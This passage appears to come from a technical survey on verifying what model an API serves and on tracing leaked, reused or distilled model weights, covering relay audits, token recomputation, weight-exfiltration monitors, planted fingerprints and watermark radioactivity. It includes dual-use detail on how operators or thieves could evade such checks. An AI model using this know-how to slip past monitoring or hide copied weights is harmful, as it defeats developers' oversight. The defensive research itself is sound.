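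The tester certifies the relay once E reaches 20. If the relay is cheating, the bets are fair and E does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds even if the tester checks E after every puzzle and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

Zhang and colleagues could audit 20 of the 27 models they tried. On a relay they built, SWAP certified every honest service, but also 3.7 per cent of those that had secretly lowered the effort level. An audit cost no more than $0.20 for 13 of the 20 models, but $3.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. SWAP does not work for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers to the puzzles were about equally good at both effort levels.

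A certificate does not show which model the relay serves. A relay could substitute a cheaper model and still pass if that model also solved more puzzles at the higher effort.

### References that share the conversation

Most tests of model identity so far use single prompts, but a model's answers also depend on the earlier conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied relays that use the advertised model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. In eight-turn conversations, the switch saved the relay 52 to 61 per cent of the bill.

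A switch of models partway through a conversation is hard to detect because the second model imitates the first. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a whole conversation, the classifier correctly ruled out Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the writer of the fifth reply in 97 per cent of cases. This fell to 72 per cent when Sonnet had written the first four replies. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

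To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies while keeping their content. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute's next reply look more like that model's, so the substitute was picking up style and not just content. Formatting explained part of the effect, especially when both models came from the same developer.

Long conversations also change the answers of genuine models. Asked for a random digit at the start of a conversation, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 94 per cent of the time, but after a long conversation it answered 7 77 per cent of the time. A test that used random-number questions and references from fresh conversations flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28 per cent of them. Tian tried the MMD test with fresh references on nine genuine models, and it rejected each of them in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions.

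Tian's solution, LINEUP, collects the references from the same conversation. At each turn, the tester sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint four times, then ranks the relay's reply and the four official replies by how closely each resembles the advertised model's writing. If the relay is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places.

The tester converts the reply's rank among the four references into a number u between 0 and 1. A reply that ranks below all four gets a random value between 0 and 0.2. With only four references, one turn gives little evidence, because even a reply from an honestly served model ranks last a fifth of the time. The tester therefore combines the turns by adding up −2 ln(u). If u is 0.1 at each of four turns, the total is 18.4, above the 5 per cent threshold of 15.5.

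When the advertised models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP detected 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest conversations. Testing four turns required 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The test uses only ordinary conversation, so the relay can't detect it by looking for unusual questions.

The tester has to collect the references at about the same time as the relay's replies. When they were two to four days apart, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. The measure used for ranking also affects which serving differences cause false alarms. In experiments with open-weight models, ranking replies by their probability under the advertised model flagged every honest conversation served at a different temperature. Ranking them with the neural classifier flagged at most 14 per cent of honest conversations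 when the temperature, top_p, system prompt or numerical precision changed.

### Recomputing each token

A verifier can check outputs much more effectively if the provider shares the random seed, the number the server's software uses to generate its random choices. With the seed, the weights and the sampling settings, the verifier can work out which token the model should have picked at each position.

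*DiFR* describes this check for a common sampling method. The software adds a random amount to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random amounts, and the temperature scales them. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures the gap between the highest total and the total for the token the provider returned.

Suppose the totals after "The weather today was cold and" are 2.4 for "overcast", 2.3 for "grey" and −3 for "purple". If the provider returned "overcast", the gap is zero. If it returned "grey", the gap is 0.1, which rounding differences between two computers could explain. If it returned "purple", the gap is 5.4, which is too large for rounding differences to plausibly explain.

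In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. *DiFR* reports that 300 tokens are enough to tell 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). The verifier can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating it.

Here too, the verifier has to decide which set-ups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the test allowed for two types of graphics processor, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. One popular program for running models caused about as much difference from the reference as a reduction in precision that the researchers counted as a fault, so they left the program out of the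 main group of set-ups they treated as honest.

A customer seldom has the provider's seed. But the software makes no random choices at temperature zero, so anyone with the weights can check an open-weight model's endpoint this way.

Developers can use the same check to limit leaks of their own weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls a server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its answers. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of answers and compares each token with the one the seed should produce.

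Because honest answers deviate so little, Rinberg and colleagues can put an upper limit on how much information leaves the server unnoticed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced this limit to less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. In their example, a leak that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The limit covers only leaks through the model's answers, and they assume the intruder cannot predict which answers the trusted server will check.

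Continuous monitoring makes false alarms harder to control, since even a rare one will eventually occur if the developer checks enough answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that honest servers returned a different token from the verifier at 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of positions, depending on the model. Between 41 and 87 per cent of complete answers contained at least one mismatch, so raising an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

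Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead measure how often honest answers contain mismatches with gaps of various sizes. They use a betting method like SWAP's to accumulate evidence that such mismatches have become more common. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and server software stay similar to those used for calibration, so a developer who updates the software may have to calibrate the monitor again.

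## Tests for leaked or reused weights

A developer whose weights have been leaked or licensed to others can test any service that might be running them. The operator usually reveals only the model's outputs and may have changed the weights by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging them with another model's weights (often by averaging). The developer therefore needs a pattern of answers that survives these changes but does not appear in unrelated models. It can plant a pattern before release or look for one that the model already has.

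### Planting secret answers

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to plant answers in models that generate text. The owner writes ten secret prompts, each a meaningless string of Chinese and Japanese characters and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The owner fine-tunes the model to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog, mixing in 50 ordinary instructions to preserve its normal behaviour. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters took under a minute on one graphics processor. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret prompts and counts how often it answers with the Japanese word.

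The researchers planted these answers in 11 models and then fine-tuned the models on public instructions or conversations, as a user might. All the planted answers survived in the most durable version of the method, but checking for them requires part of the suspect model's weights. In a version that needs only outputs, ten of the 11 models gave the planted answer to just 32 to 44 per cent of the secret prompts.

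Rewriting the prompts made the output-only version much more durable. The researchers placed each secret string in a short dialogue and trained the model only on the answer. After further fine-tuning, 11 of 12 models gave every planted answer, and the other gave 75 per cent of them. None of the 12 gave a planted answer in response to ordinary prompts, but one did so for 36 per cent of strings that resembled the secret ones. This would make the fingerprint easier for an operator to discover.

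Xu, Han and Xing (2025) got much worse results when they repeated the method in *EverTracer*. After fine-tuning on any of three datasets, their LLaMA2 7B and LLaMA3 8B models gave none of the planted answers, while Mistral 7B gave 75 to 100 per cent of them. In the original experiments, LLaMA2 7B kept all its planted answers after fine-tuning on one of the same datasets, with more passes through the data. The two teams probably planted the answers differently, so an owner should measure how many answers survive fine-tuning in its own model before relying on the method.

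### Planting thousands of answers

Each test reveals its secret prompts to the suspect's operator, who can then block them, so an owner with only ten prompts may soon run out. Prompts made of random characters are also easy to filter. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the openings of ordinary English sentences as prompts. Random answers to such prompts conflict with what the model has learned, and planting more than 256 of them noticeably lowered its scores on standard tests.

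Nasery and colleagues solved this by planting answers that are unusual but plausible. The owner lists the model's possible next tokens from most to least likely, skips the top ones that together hold 80 per cent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. After "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", for instance, most people would expect "in", but the planted answer was "as". They planted 24,576 such answers in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its test scores.

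The random choice also limits false alarms. An unrelated model cannot know which of the three tokens the owner picked, so its chance of matching any one answer is at most 1/3. If the owner sends M prompts, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least m of them is at most

Σ C(M, j) (1/3)ʲ (2/3)ᴹ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to M

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from M. If the owner sends ten prompts and requires eight matches, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.34 per cent. But a copy that has kept 77 per cent of its planted answers would reach eight matches only 59 per cent of the time. With 50 prompts and a threshold of 30, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.01 per cent and the test detects the copy 99.8 per cent of the time.

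False alarms should be rarer than this in practice, because Nasery and colleagues found that most unrelated models gave the planted token with a probability well below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the chance of eight matches in ten is about 4 in 10 million. The calculation does not apply to the hedgehog prompts because they all have the same answer, so a model that gave it once might well give it again.

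Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 answers in a model and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. After fine-tuning, 77 per cent of the planted answers survived, but only 9 per cent did when the answers were random. With 8,192 planted answers, more than 60 per cent survived, which left the owner about 5,000 to use.

Merging weakened the fingerprint gradually. In an equal merge with the Instruct version of the same model, 61 per cent of the planted answers remained, but only 11 per cent remained when the fingerprinted model made up a fifth of the mixture. Adding a system prompt cut matches from 99 to 55 per cent without changing the weights. Including system prompts when planting the answers restored the rate to 98.5 per cent.

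An owner who shares weights with several companies can plant different answers in each copy to learn whose copy leaked. Companies that pooled their copies could avoid being identified by withholding any answer on which the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore planted each answer in a random 24.3 per cent of copies, so that any three copies share about 1.4 per cent of the answers, or 29 of 2,048. Three colluding companies cannot spot these 29 by comparing copies, because all three copies contain them. Another company's copy contains only about 7 of the 29. In experiments with more than 2,048 answers, the method almost always identified at least one of three colluders.

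### Planting ordinary text

Xu and colleagues plant a memory of ordinary text instead of a secret answer. Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 passages, such as news articles. The owner later checks whether the suspect finds those exact passages more likely than copies with some words replaced. Because some passages are naturally more likely than their altered copies, the owner also trains a reference model on similar passages and subtracts its result:

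score = (fall in log probability under the suspect) − (fall under the reference model)

If replacing words lowers a passage's log probability by 15 under the suspect model and by 8 under the reference model, the score is the difference, 7. This suggests that the suspect model has memorised the original wording.

This test needs the suspect model's log probabilities for text that the owner supplies, so an API that returns them only for the tokens it generates is not enough. *FLIPS* (2026) likewise excludes log-probability methods from settings where the tester sees only text.

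At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, EverTracer recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the passages before any changes to the model. After fine-tuning, the percentage depended on the passages. For LLaMA3 8B, EverTracer recognised 19 to 38 per cent of passages from AG News but 91 to 96 per cent of those from XSum, both collections of news articles.

Even a low rate can be strong evidence. The worst result with AG News was 18 passages out of 100, when false alarms alone should produce about 5. If the passages are independent, chance would produce 18 or more only about twice in a million tests. However, both collections are public, so an unrelated model might have memorised the same articles. An owner could avoid this problem by using private text.

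### Prompts optimised for one model

A developer that planted nothing in its model before release can search for prompts that already make the model respond in an unusual way. For example, the developer might look for a prompt that makes the model say the sun is green. A program adds random characters to a question about the sun's colour, then uses the model's weights to find which changes to those characters make "green" more likely. It keeps changing them until the model gives that answer. The developer hopes that descendants of the model will respond the same way and that unrelated models will not. The developer needs its own model's weights for the search, but can test a suspect model using only the text it produces.

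Xu and colleagues compared one such method, ProFlingo, with three planted fingerprints on LLaMA2 7B. HashChain attaches fixed answers to ordinary-sounding questions. The table gives the percentage of expected answers that the model returned or, for EverTracer with AG News, the percentage of passages recognised.

| Change to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | HashChain | ProFlingo | EverTracer |
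|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 98 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations | 0 | 0 | 74 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned on Dolly instructions | 0 | 0 | 74 | 78 |
| Pruned 20%, at random | 0 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Pruned 5%, smallest weights (L1) | 0 | 30 | 4 | 13 |
| Pruned 5%, smallest weights (L2) | 0 | 40 | 12 | 16 |
| Pruned 20%, least important weights | 0 | 70 | 2 | 72 |

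ProFlingo's prompts survived fine-tuning well but pruning badly. The last row matters most for pruned copies because a thief would probably remove the least important weights, which preserves more of the model's knowledge. EverTracer was also the most robust of the four when Xu and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Mistral 7B with its Instruct version, and it still worked when the fingerprinted model made up only a tenth of the mixture.

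Optimised prompts are easy to block because they look like gibberish. ProFlingo's prompts had a perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, above 5,000, compared with 124 to 173 for ordinary instructions. The prompts are also fragile. Deleting 5 per cent of their characters reduced the share of expected answers from LLaMA2 from 100 to 26 per cent. The search for prompts can fail altogether on reasoning models. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) could not get a similar method, TRAP, to find working prompts for any of the three reasoning models they tested.

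### Measuring how answers respond to small changes

ModelDiff identifies copied classifiers by how their outputs change when an image is altered. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. Its method, ZeroPrint, was first released in October 2025 and needs no weights or probabilities from either model.

1. The tester takes two prompts that ask for code to be completed and makes four variants of each by replacing words with near-synonyms.
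2. The tester sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.
3. A separate model converts every prompt and answer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The tester averages the vectors of the 20 answers to each prompt.
4. For each original prompt, the tester estimates a matrix J that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the answer, by minimising

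   Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖²

   where Δx is the change in the prompt's vector, Δy is the change in the answer's vector and α sets a penalty that keeps the entries of J small.
5. The tester averages the two matrices and measures how closely the suspect's result correlates with the victim's.

If the vectors were single numbers, J would be a slope. A prompt change of 0.2 that moved the answer by 0.1 would give a slope of about 0.5. With vectors of 768 numbers, J has almost 590,000 entries, and the tester estimates each matrix from only four prompt variants. The fingerprint is therefore a very rough estimate. Using 14 variants per prompt instead of four improved it, raising the AUC from 0.720 to 0.778.

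These results come from LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 models built on seven base models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions. ZeroPrint's AUC was slightly higher than TRAP's 0.712, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, ZeroPrint detected 37 per cent of related models and TRAP detected 23 per cent.

### Scoring the suspect's text with the victim's weights

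The owner of leaked weights can learn much more from the suspect's text by calculating how likely each token is under those weights. Yang and colleagues' TOPF method does this. Like API-TAIL, it needs token probabilities from the named or victim model but only text from the suspect.

The owner sends the suspect 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. For each token in the answers, the owner then calculates the probability assigned by the victim and by three unrelated reference models. The references are needed because any competent model assigns high probability to easy text. A small neural network, trained on answers from the victim and the references, converts the four sets of probabilities into a vector. The suspect's score is high if its average vector is close to the victim's, and closer to the victim's than to the references'.

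Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on descendants of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The margin in the table is the average probability that the victim gives to the suspect's tokens, minus the highest average that any reference model gives to them. It was 0.126 for the victim's own text and −0.045 for text from independent models.

| Change to the model | Margin | AUC, TOPF | AUC, ZeroPrint |
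|---|---|---|---|
| Added document search | 0.096 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 0.108 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.063 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Merging | −0.033 | 0.114 | 0.171 |

Quantization hardly changes the text's probabilities, while fine-tuning shifts them towards the new training data. Merging mixes in another model's behavior and makes the margin negative, meaning that one of the references gave the text a higher average probability than the victim did. With an AUC of 0.114, the merged model looked less like a descendant of the victim than most unrelated models did. The experiment had only one merged model and one quantized model, so neither figure is a reliable average. Still, an owner who expects someone to merge its model would do better to plant answers than to rely on TOPF.

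At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, TOPF detected 89 to 93 per cent of the descendants of three reasoning models. Among standard language models, it detected 100 per cent of the descendants of Qwen2.5 7B, 87 per cent for Mistral 7B and only 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. TRAP detected 74 per cent of the Llama descendants. When Yang and colleagues set the threshold on one group of models and tested it on another, TOPF classified 82 to 96 per cent of suspects correctly, depending on the victim. Error rates of 4 to 18 per cent are too high to support an accusation on their own, and Yang and colleagues recommend using the method only as supporting evidence.

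Yang and colleagues also tested a method that compares the suspect's token scores with the victim's last layer. It performed about as well as TOPF when the suspect returned scores for its whole vocabulary, but was little better than guessing when the suspect returned only the top 20, the most that the commercial APIs described earlier return.

### Why comparing weights works better

Researchers call a test "white-box" if it requires the suspect's weights and "black-box" if it uses only outputs. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to identify copied language models, introduced LeafBench to compare the two. White-box tests were much more reliable, and those that examine the weights directly were nearly perfect. The table adds later LeafBench results, with detection rates at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The first two rows come from *SELF* (2025), which used 65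 of LeafBench's models, and the rest come from the ZeroPrint experiments.

| Method | What it examines | AUC | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Weights | 0.986 | 98 |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.987 | 89 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63 |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 37 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.661 | 33 |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25 |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 23 |

REEF detected 63 per cent of related models in both experiments, so the smaller set of models does not explain the gap. Model Equality Testing and LLMmap are also at a disadvantage here because their purpose is to identify which model an endpoint serves, not to find modified descendants.

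Weights are easier to recognise because a model has billions of them, and separately trained models end up with very different values. But measuring the distance between two sets of weights is not enough to tell whether one derives from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports an average distance of 189 between LLaMA2 7B and Llemma, a descendant with extensive further training, but only 145 between LLaMA2 and the unrelated model Amber. Successful methods look for properties of the weights that further training tends to preserve. They can still miss a merged model, as *SELF* did when the victim model made up only a small share of the merge.

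The output doesn't show much of this information. A model might give "grey" a probability of 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, but a tester who sees "grey" once cannot detect the change. Random sampling also makes the same model's answers vary. Sending each prompt 20 times instead of once raised ZeroPrint's AUC from 0.607 to 0.720, but more repetitions brought little further improvement.

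Shao and colleagues also explain the reasoning behind ZeroPrint mathematically. They consider a single unit of a neural network, y = f(wx + k), where w is a weight and f is a curved function. They prove that, under certain approximations, the slope dy/dx reveals more about w than the output y does. The proof covers only one unit with continuous inputs, not a language model that receives and produces words. ZeroPrint's modest advantage over other black-box methods suggests that a rough estimate of the slope loses most of the theoretical benefit.

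Shared components can also make a match misleading. Models that handle both images and text often reuse a published language model. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for instance, are both built on Qwen2. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) found that fingerprints designed for language models can fail to distinguish such systems. In these cases the test may have correctly detected the shared language model's weights, but the match does not show that one developer copied the other's system.

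## Tests for training on another model's outputs

A surrogate has none of the victim's weights, so it lacks most of the patterns that survive when someone fine-tunes or quantizes a stolen model. The extractor may also have mixed the victim's answers with far more text from elsewhere.

A developer can make such copying easier to detect by adding a secret signal, based on a random key, to its model's answers before anyone collects them. An unrelated model may agree with the victim about every fact, but it will match the key only by chance. Without this signal, the developer has to judge whether the suspect agrees with the victim more than unrelated models do.

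### A secret list of favoured tokens

Watermarks that identify text as AI-generated can serve as the signal. In a common design, the server feeds a secret key and the preceding few tokens, called the window, into a hash function. The function's output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary, called the green list, which changes with each new window. The server adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then picks the next token as usual.

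Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only plausible words after "The weather today was cold and", and they are equally likely. If δ is 3 and only "overcast" is green, its odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability goes from 50 to 95 per cent.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a surrogate trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. The surrogate learns thousands of separate word patterns from this text, such as "overcast" usually following "cold and", but it doesn't learn the key or the rule behind the green lists. Because the lists for different windows are unrelated, the surrogate favours green tokens only after windows that appeared in its training data.

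The owner tests a suspect by scoring N of its tokens and counting how many are green. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the count S follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is

p = Σ C(N, j) γʲ (1 − γ)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = S to N

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 26 per cent of the suspect's tokens are green. Chance alone would produce at least that high a share about a quarter of the time in a sample of 1,000 tokens, but less than once in a trillion tests with 100,000 tokens. The owner can therefore detect even a small excess of green tokens by collecting a lot of text.

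Sander and colleagues strengthen the test by scoring only tokens whose windows also occur in the victim's watermarked text, since the suspect can't have learned anything about the others. In one experiment with 75,000 scored tokens, this lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². An owner who has the suspect's weights can strengthen the test further by running the victim's text through the suspect and scoring the token it predicts at each position.

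The prompts can cause false alarms because the owner takes them from watermarked text. A model that was never trained on watermarked text can still repeat a phrase from its prompt, including the green tokens in it. The test therefore skips any window that appeared in the prompt and counts each combination of window and token only once. When Sander and colleagues counted each combination once but did not skip windows from the prompt, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that were not trained on watermarked data. With both rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

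### How much watermarked text is enough

For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which 0 to 100 per cent of the pairs were watermarked. The table gives the smallest watermarked share at which they report strong evidence, and the p-value they obtained.

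| What the owner has kept | With the suspect's weights | With the suspect's text only |
|---|---|---|
| The answers it gave the extractor | 1%, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1%, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| None of those answers, only similar watermarked text | 5%, p below 10⁻⁵ | 10%, p below 10⁻⁵ |

Keeping the answers helps because the owner can then ask the suspect model the same questions it trained on. One per cent of the data is only about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, whereas the text-only tests used roughly 10,000 queries to score 600,000 tokens.

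The length of the window matters even more than the share. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained Llama-7B on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9B. They tried the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a series of keyed knockout rounds between candidates. The table compares their p-values, from a million tokens of the surrogate's text, with those that Sander and colleagues got from 30,000 tokens. Every surrogate was trained only on watermarked text.

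| Preceding tokens in the window | Green list, Sander and colleagues | Green list, Pan and colleagues | SynthID-Text, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | not tested | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.04 | not tested | not tested |

A longer window has more possible values, so each one appears less often in the training data and the surrogate has fewer chances to learn which tokens follow it. Pan and colleagues found almost no inherited watermark after token sequences that made up less than 1 in 20,000 of those in the training data. Inheritance also depends on the surrogate. Llama-3.2-1B did inherit SynthID-Text with a two-token window (p-value about 10⁻³²).

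Sander and colleagues found that the watermark in the victim's own text was about equally easy to detect at every window length they tried. A provider that chose its watermark to identify AI-written text may therefore have one that surrogates hardly inherit. Anthropic's watermark, for example, depends on the preceding few words, and its value as evidence of distillation would depend heavily on the number of words used.

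More thorough training makes the signal stronger. In one of Sander and colleagues' comparisons, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the average p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. In the same comparison, training only a small set of added weights on a quantized model, a common way to save memory, weakened the signal, giving a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. Further training on other text also weakens the signal. A second round of fine-tuning, on conversations written by people, raised a p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can learn to write watermarked text but lose the ability when someone fine-tunes them on normal text.

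### A wave in the probabilities

GINSEW hides a regular wave in the victim's probabilities instead of favouring a different list after each window. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, split the vocabulary at random into two equal groups. A keyed hash turns each input into a number t between 0 and 1, and the server adjusts the total probability Q of the first group to

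Q′ = (Q + ε(1 + cos(ft))) / (1 + 2ε)

where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. If Q is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the adjusted probability swings between 0.36 and 0.64 as t changes. A surrogate that learns from the answers reproduces some of this swing.

To look for the oscillation, the owner sends the suspect many inputs, records t and the first group's probability for each, and calculates how strongly the probability oscillates with t at each frequency. The score is the average strength near the secret frequency divided by the average strength elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues treat a score above 5 as evidence of copying.

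The experiments used small models trained to translate German into English or to write the last sentence of a story. For each task, the test ranked all 20 surrogates above all 30 independent models, and the signal barely reduced the victim's quality. One surrogate scored over 20 when the owner could read its probabilities, and a surrogate tested on text alone scored 8.35. The test often missed surrogates with only two layers in each half of the network, probably because they were too small to learn the signal. It also became unreliable when less than half of the training data carried the signal. Each surrogate had a single task and was trained from scratch on the victim's answers, conditions that favored learning the signal.

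### Favouring tokens that the surrogate will learn

The ordinary green-list watermark raises every green token's score by the same amount, including tokens that a surrogate would almost never write. This harms the victim's answers without teaching the surrogate much. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, put the extra weight where it should have most effect on a surrogate. The owner doesn't know which model the extractor will train, so it uses another model as a stand-in and adjusts the score of each token t in proportion to

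Δₜ = qₜ (gₜ − L)

where qₜ is the stand-in's probability for the token, gₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and L is the stand-in's total probability for all green tokens. Under a simplifying assumption about how training changes the weights, Δₜ measures how far one training step on that token would raise L.

Suppose the stand-in gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1, and only "overcast" and "windy" are green. Then L is 0.7, and the adjustments are 0.18 for "overcast", 0.03 for "windy" and −0.21 for "grey". The ordinary watermark would raise "overcast" and "windy" equally.

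The owner later measures g, the average share of green tokens that the suspect produces after n different windows, and calculates

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If γ is 0.5 and g is 0.51, then p is 0.14 with 10,000 windows and 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 100,000. The formula gives an upper limit on p, which makes false accusations less likely. An exact binomial calculation for 10,000 windows would give about 0.02.

Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 7,473 school mathematics problems and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the solutions, with Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in. They set the threshold so that the test flagged none of 100 surrogates trained on unmarked solutions. Using only the suspect's text, the test detected 55 per cent of surrogates trained on marked solutions, compared with 24 per cent for an ordinary green-list watermark that reduced the victim's accuracy by about as much.

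The fingerprint greatly reduced the victim's accuracy. The victim solved about 80 per cent of the problems with a weak fingerprint, 67 per cent with the one in this comparison and 52 per cent with a stronger one. No provider would accept such a loss for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only answers to requests that look like extraction. The extractor's data would then mix marked and unmarked answers, which weakens the evidence.

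### Comparing answers when there is no planted signal

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares a suspect model with the victim in two ways, without altering the victim. The first method sends prompts about safety and reasoning and compares the answers as vectors, which are produced by a neural network trained on known copies and unrelated models. The second asks multiple-choice questions from many subjects and counts how many of the suspect's answers differ from the victim's, whether or not the answers are correct. This count is called the Hamming distance. If the victim answers C, B, A and the suspect answers C, B, D, the distance is 1.

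DuFFin combines the two results into one score. Yan and colleagues report an AUC-like measure above 0.99 on fine-tuned, quantized and otherwise modified versions of published models, but all these suspects contained the victim's weights. DuFFin assumes that a thief's fine-tuning is too limited to change a model's knowledge across many subjects. Training a surrogate on the victim's answers may also be too limited to change the knowledge of its starting model, which would make the surrogate harder to detect.

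### The same methods after 1,000 queries

Liu and colleagues ran the same test on all four methods in the defence experiments of MEA-Bench, the benchmark of extraction attacks described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using three of the benchmark's extraction methods. For each planted signal, they trained one surrogate on unmarked answers and another on marked ones. The table gives the two surrogates' scores in that order.

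| Test | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity, p-value | 0.36; 0.32 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸; 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03; 0.18 |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting, p-value | 1; 1 | 0.92; 0.88 | 1; 1 |
| GINSEW, signal-to-noise score | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰; 2.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻²²; 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰; 7.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

None of the nine comparisons shows a usable inherited signal. For SODA, the radioactivity test found more evidence of a watermark in the surrogate trained without watermarked outputs than in the one trained on them.

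The QEDKS results are more troubling. A surrogate trained on unmarked answers produced a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. A valid test would give an innocent model a p-value this low only about once in 38 million attempts, so the calculation must have gone wrong somewhere. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause, but green tokens copied from prompts produced similar false alarms in Sander and colleagues' experiments.

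Liu and colleagues say GINSEW separated marked from unmarked surrogates most clearly for QEDKS, where the marked surrogate's score was 24 times the unmarked one's. Both scores are ratios, and both were still more than 20 orders of magnitude below the threshold of 5. Ordinary noise has some strength at every frequency, so values this close to zero look more like an implementation problem than a weak watermark, and they are poor evidence for or against GINSEW.

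The benchmark used only DuFFin's multiple-choice comparison. Liu and colleagues took 508 questions to which every model gave a valid answer and measured how often each model chose the same option as the victim.

| Model | Role in the test | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.547 |
| QEDKS surrogate | Copy | 0.467 |
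| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Control | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control and starting model | 0.278 |
| SODA surrogate | Copy | 0.254 |
| SeqKD surrogate | Copy | 0.252 |

The AUC was 0.167, far worse than guessing. The copy scored higher than the control in only two of the 12 possible copy-control pairs, both involving the QEDKS surrogate. Two of the controls still agreed with the victim more than that surrogate did.

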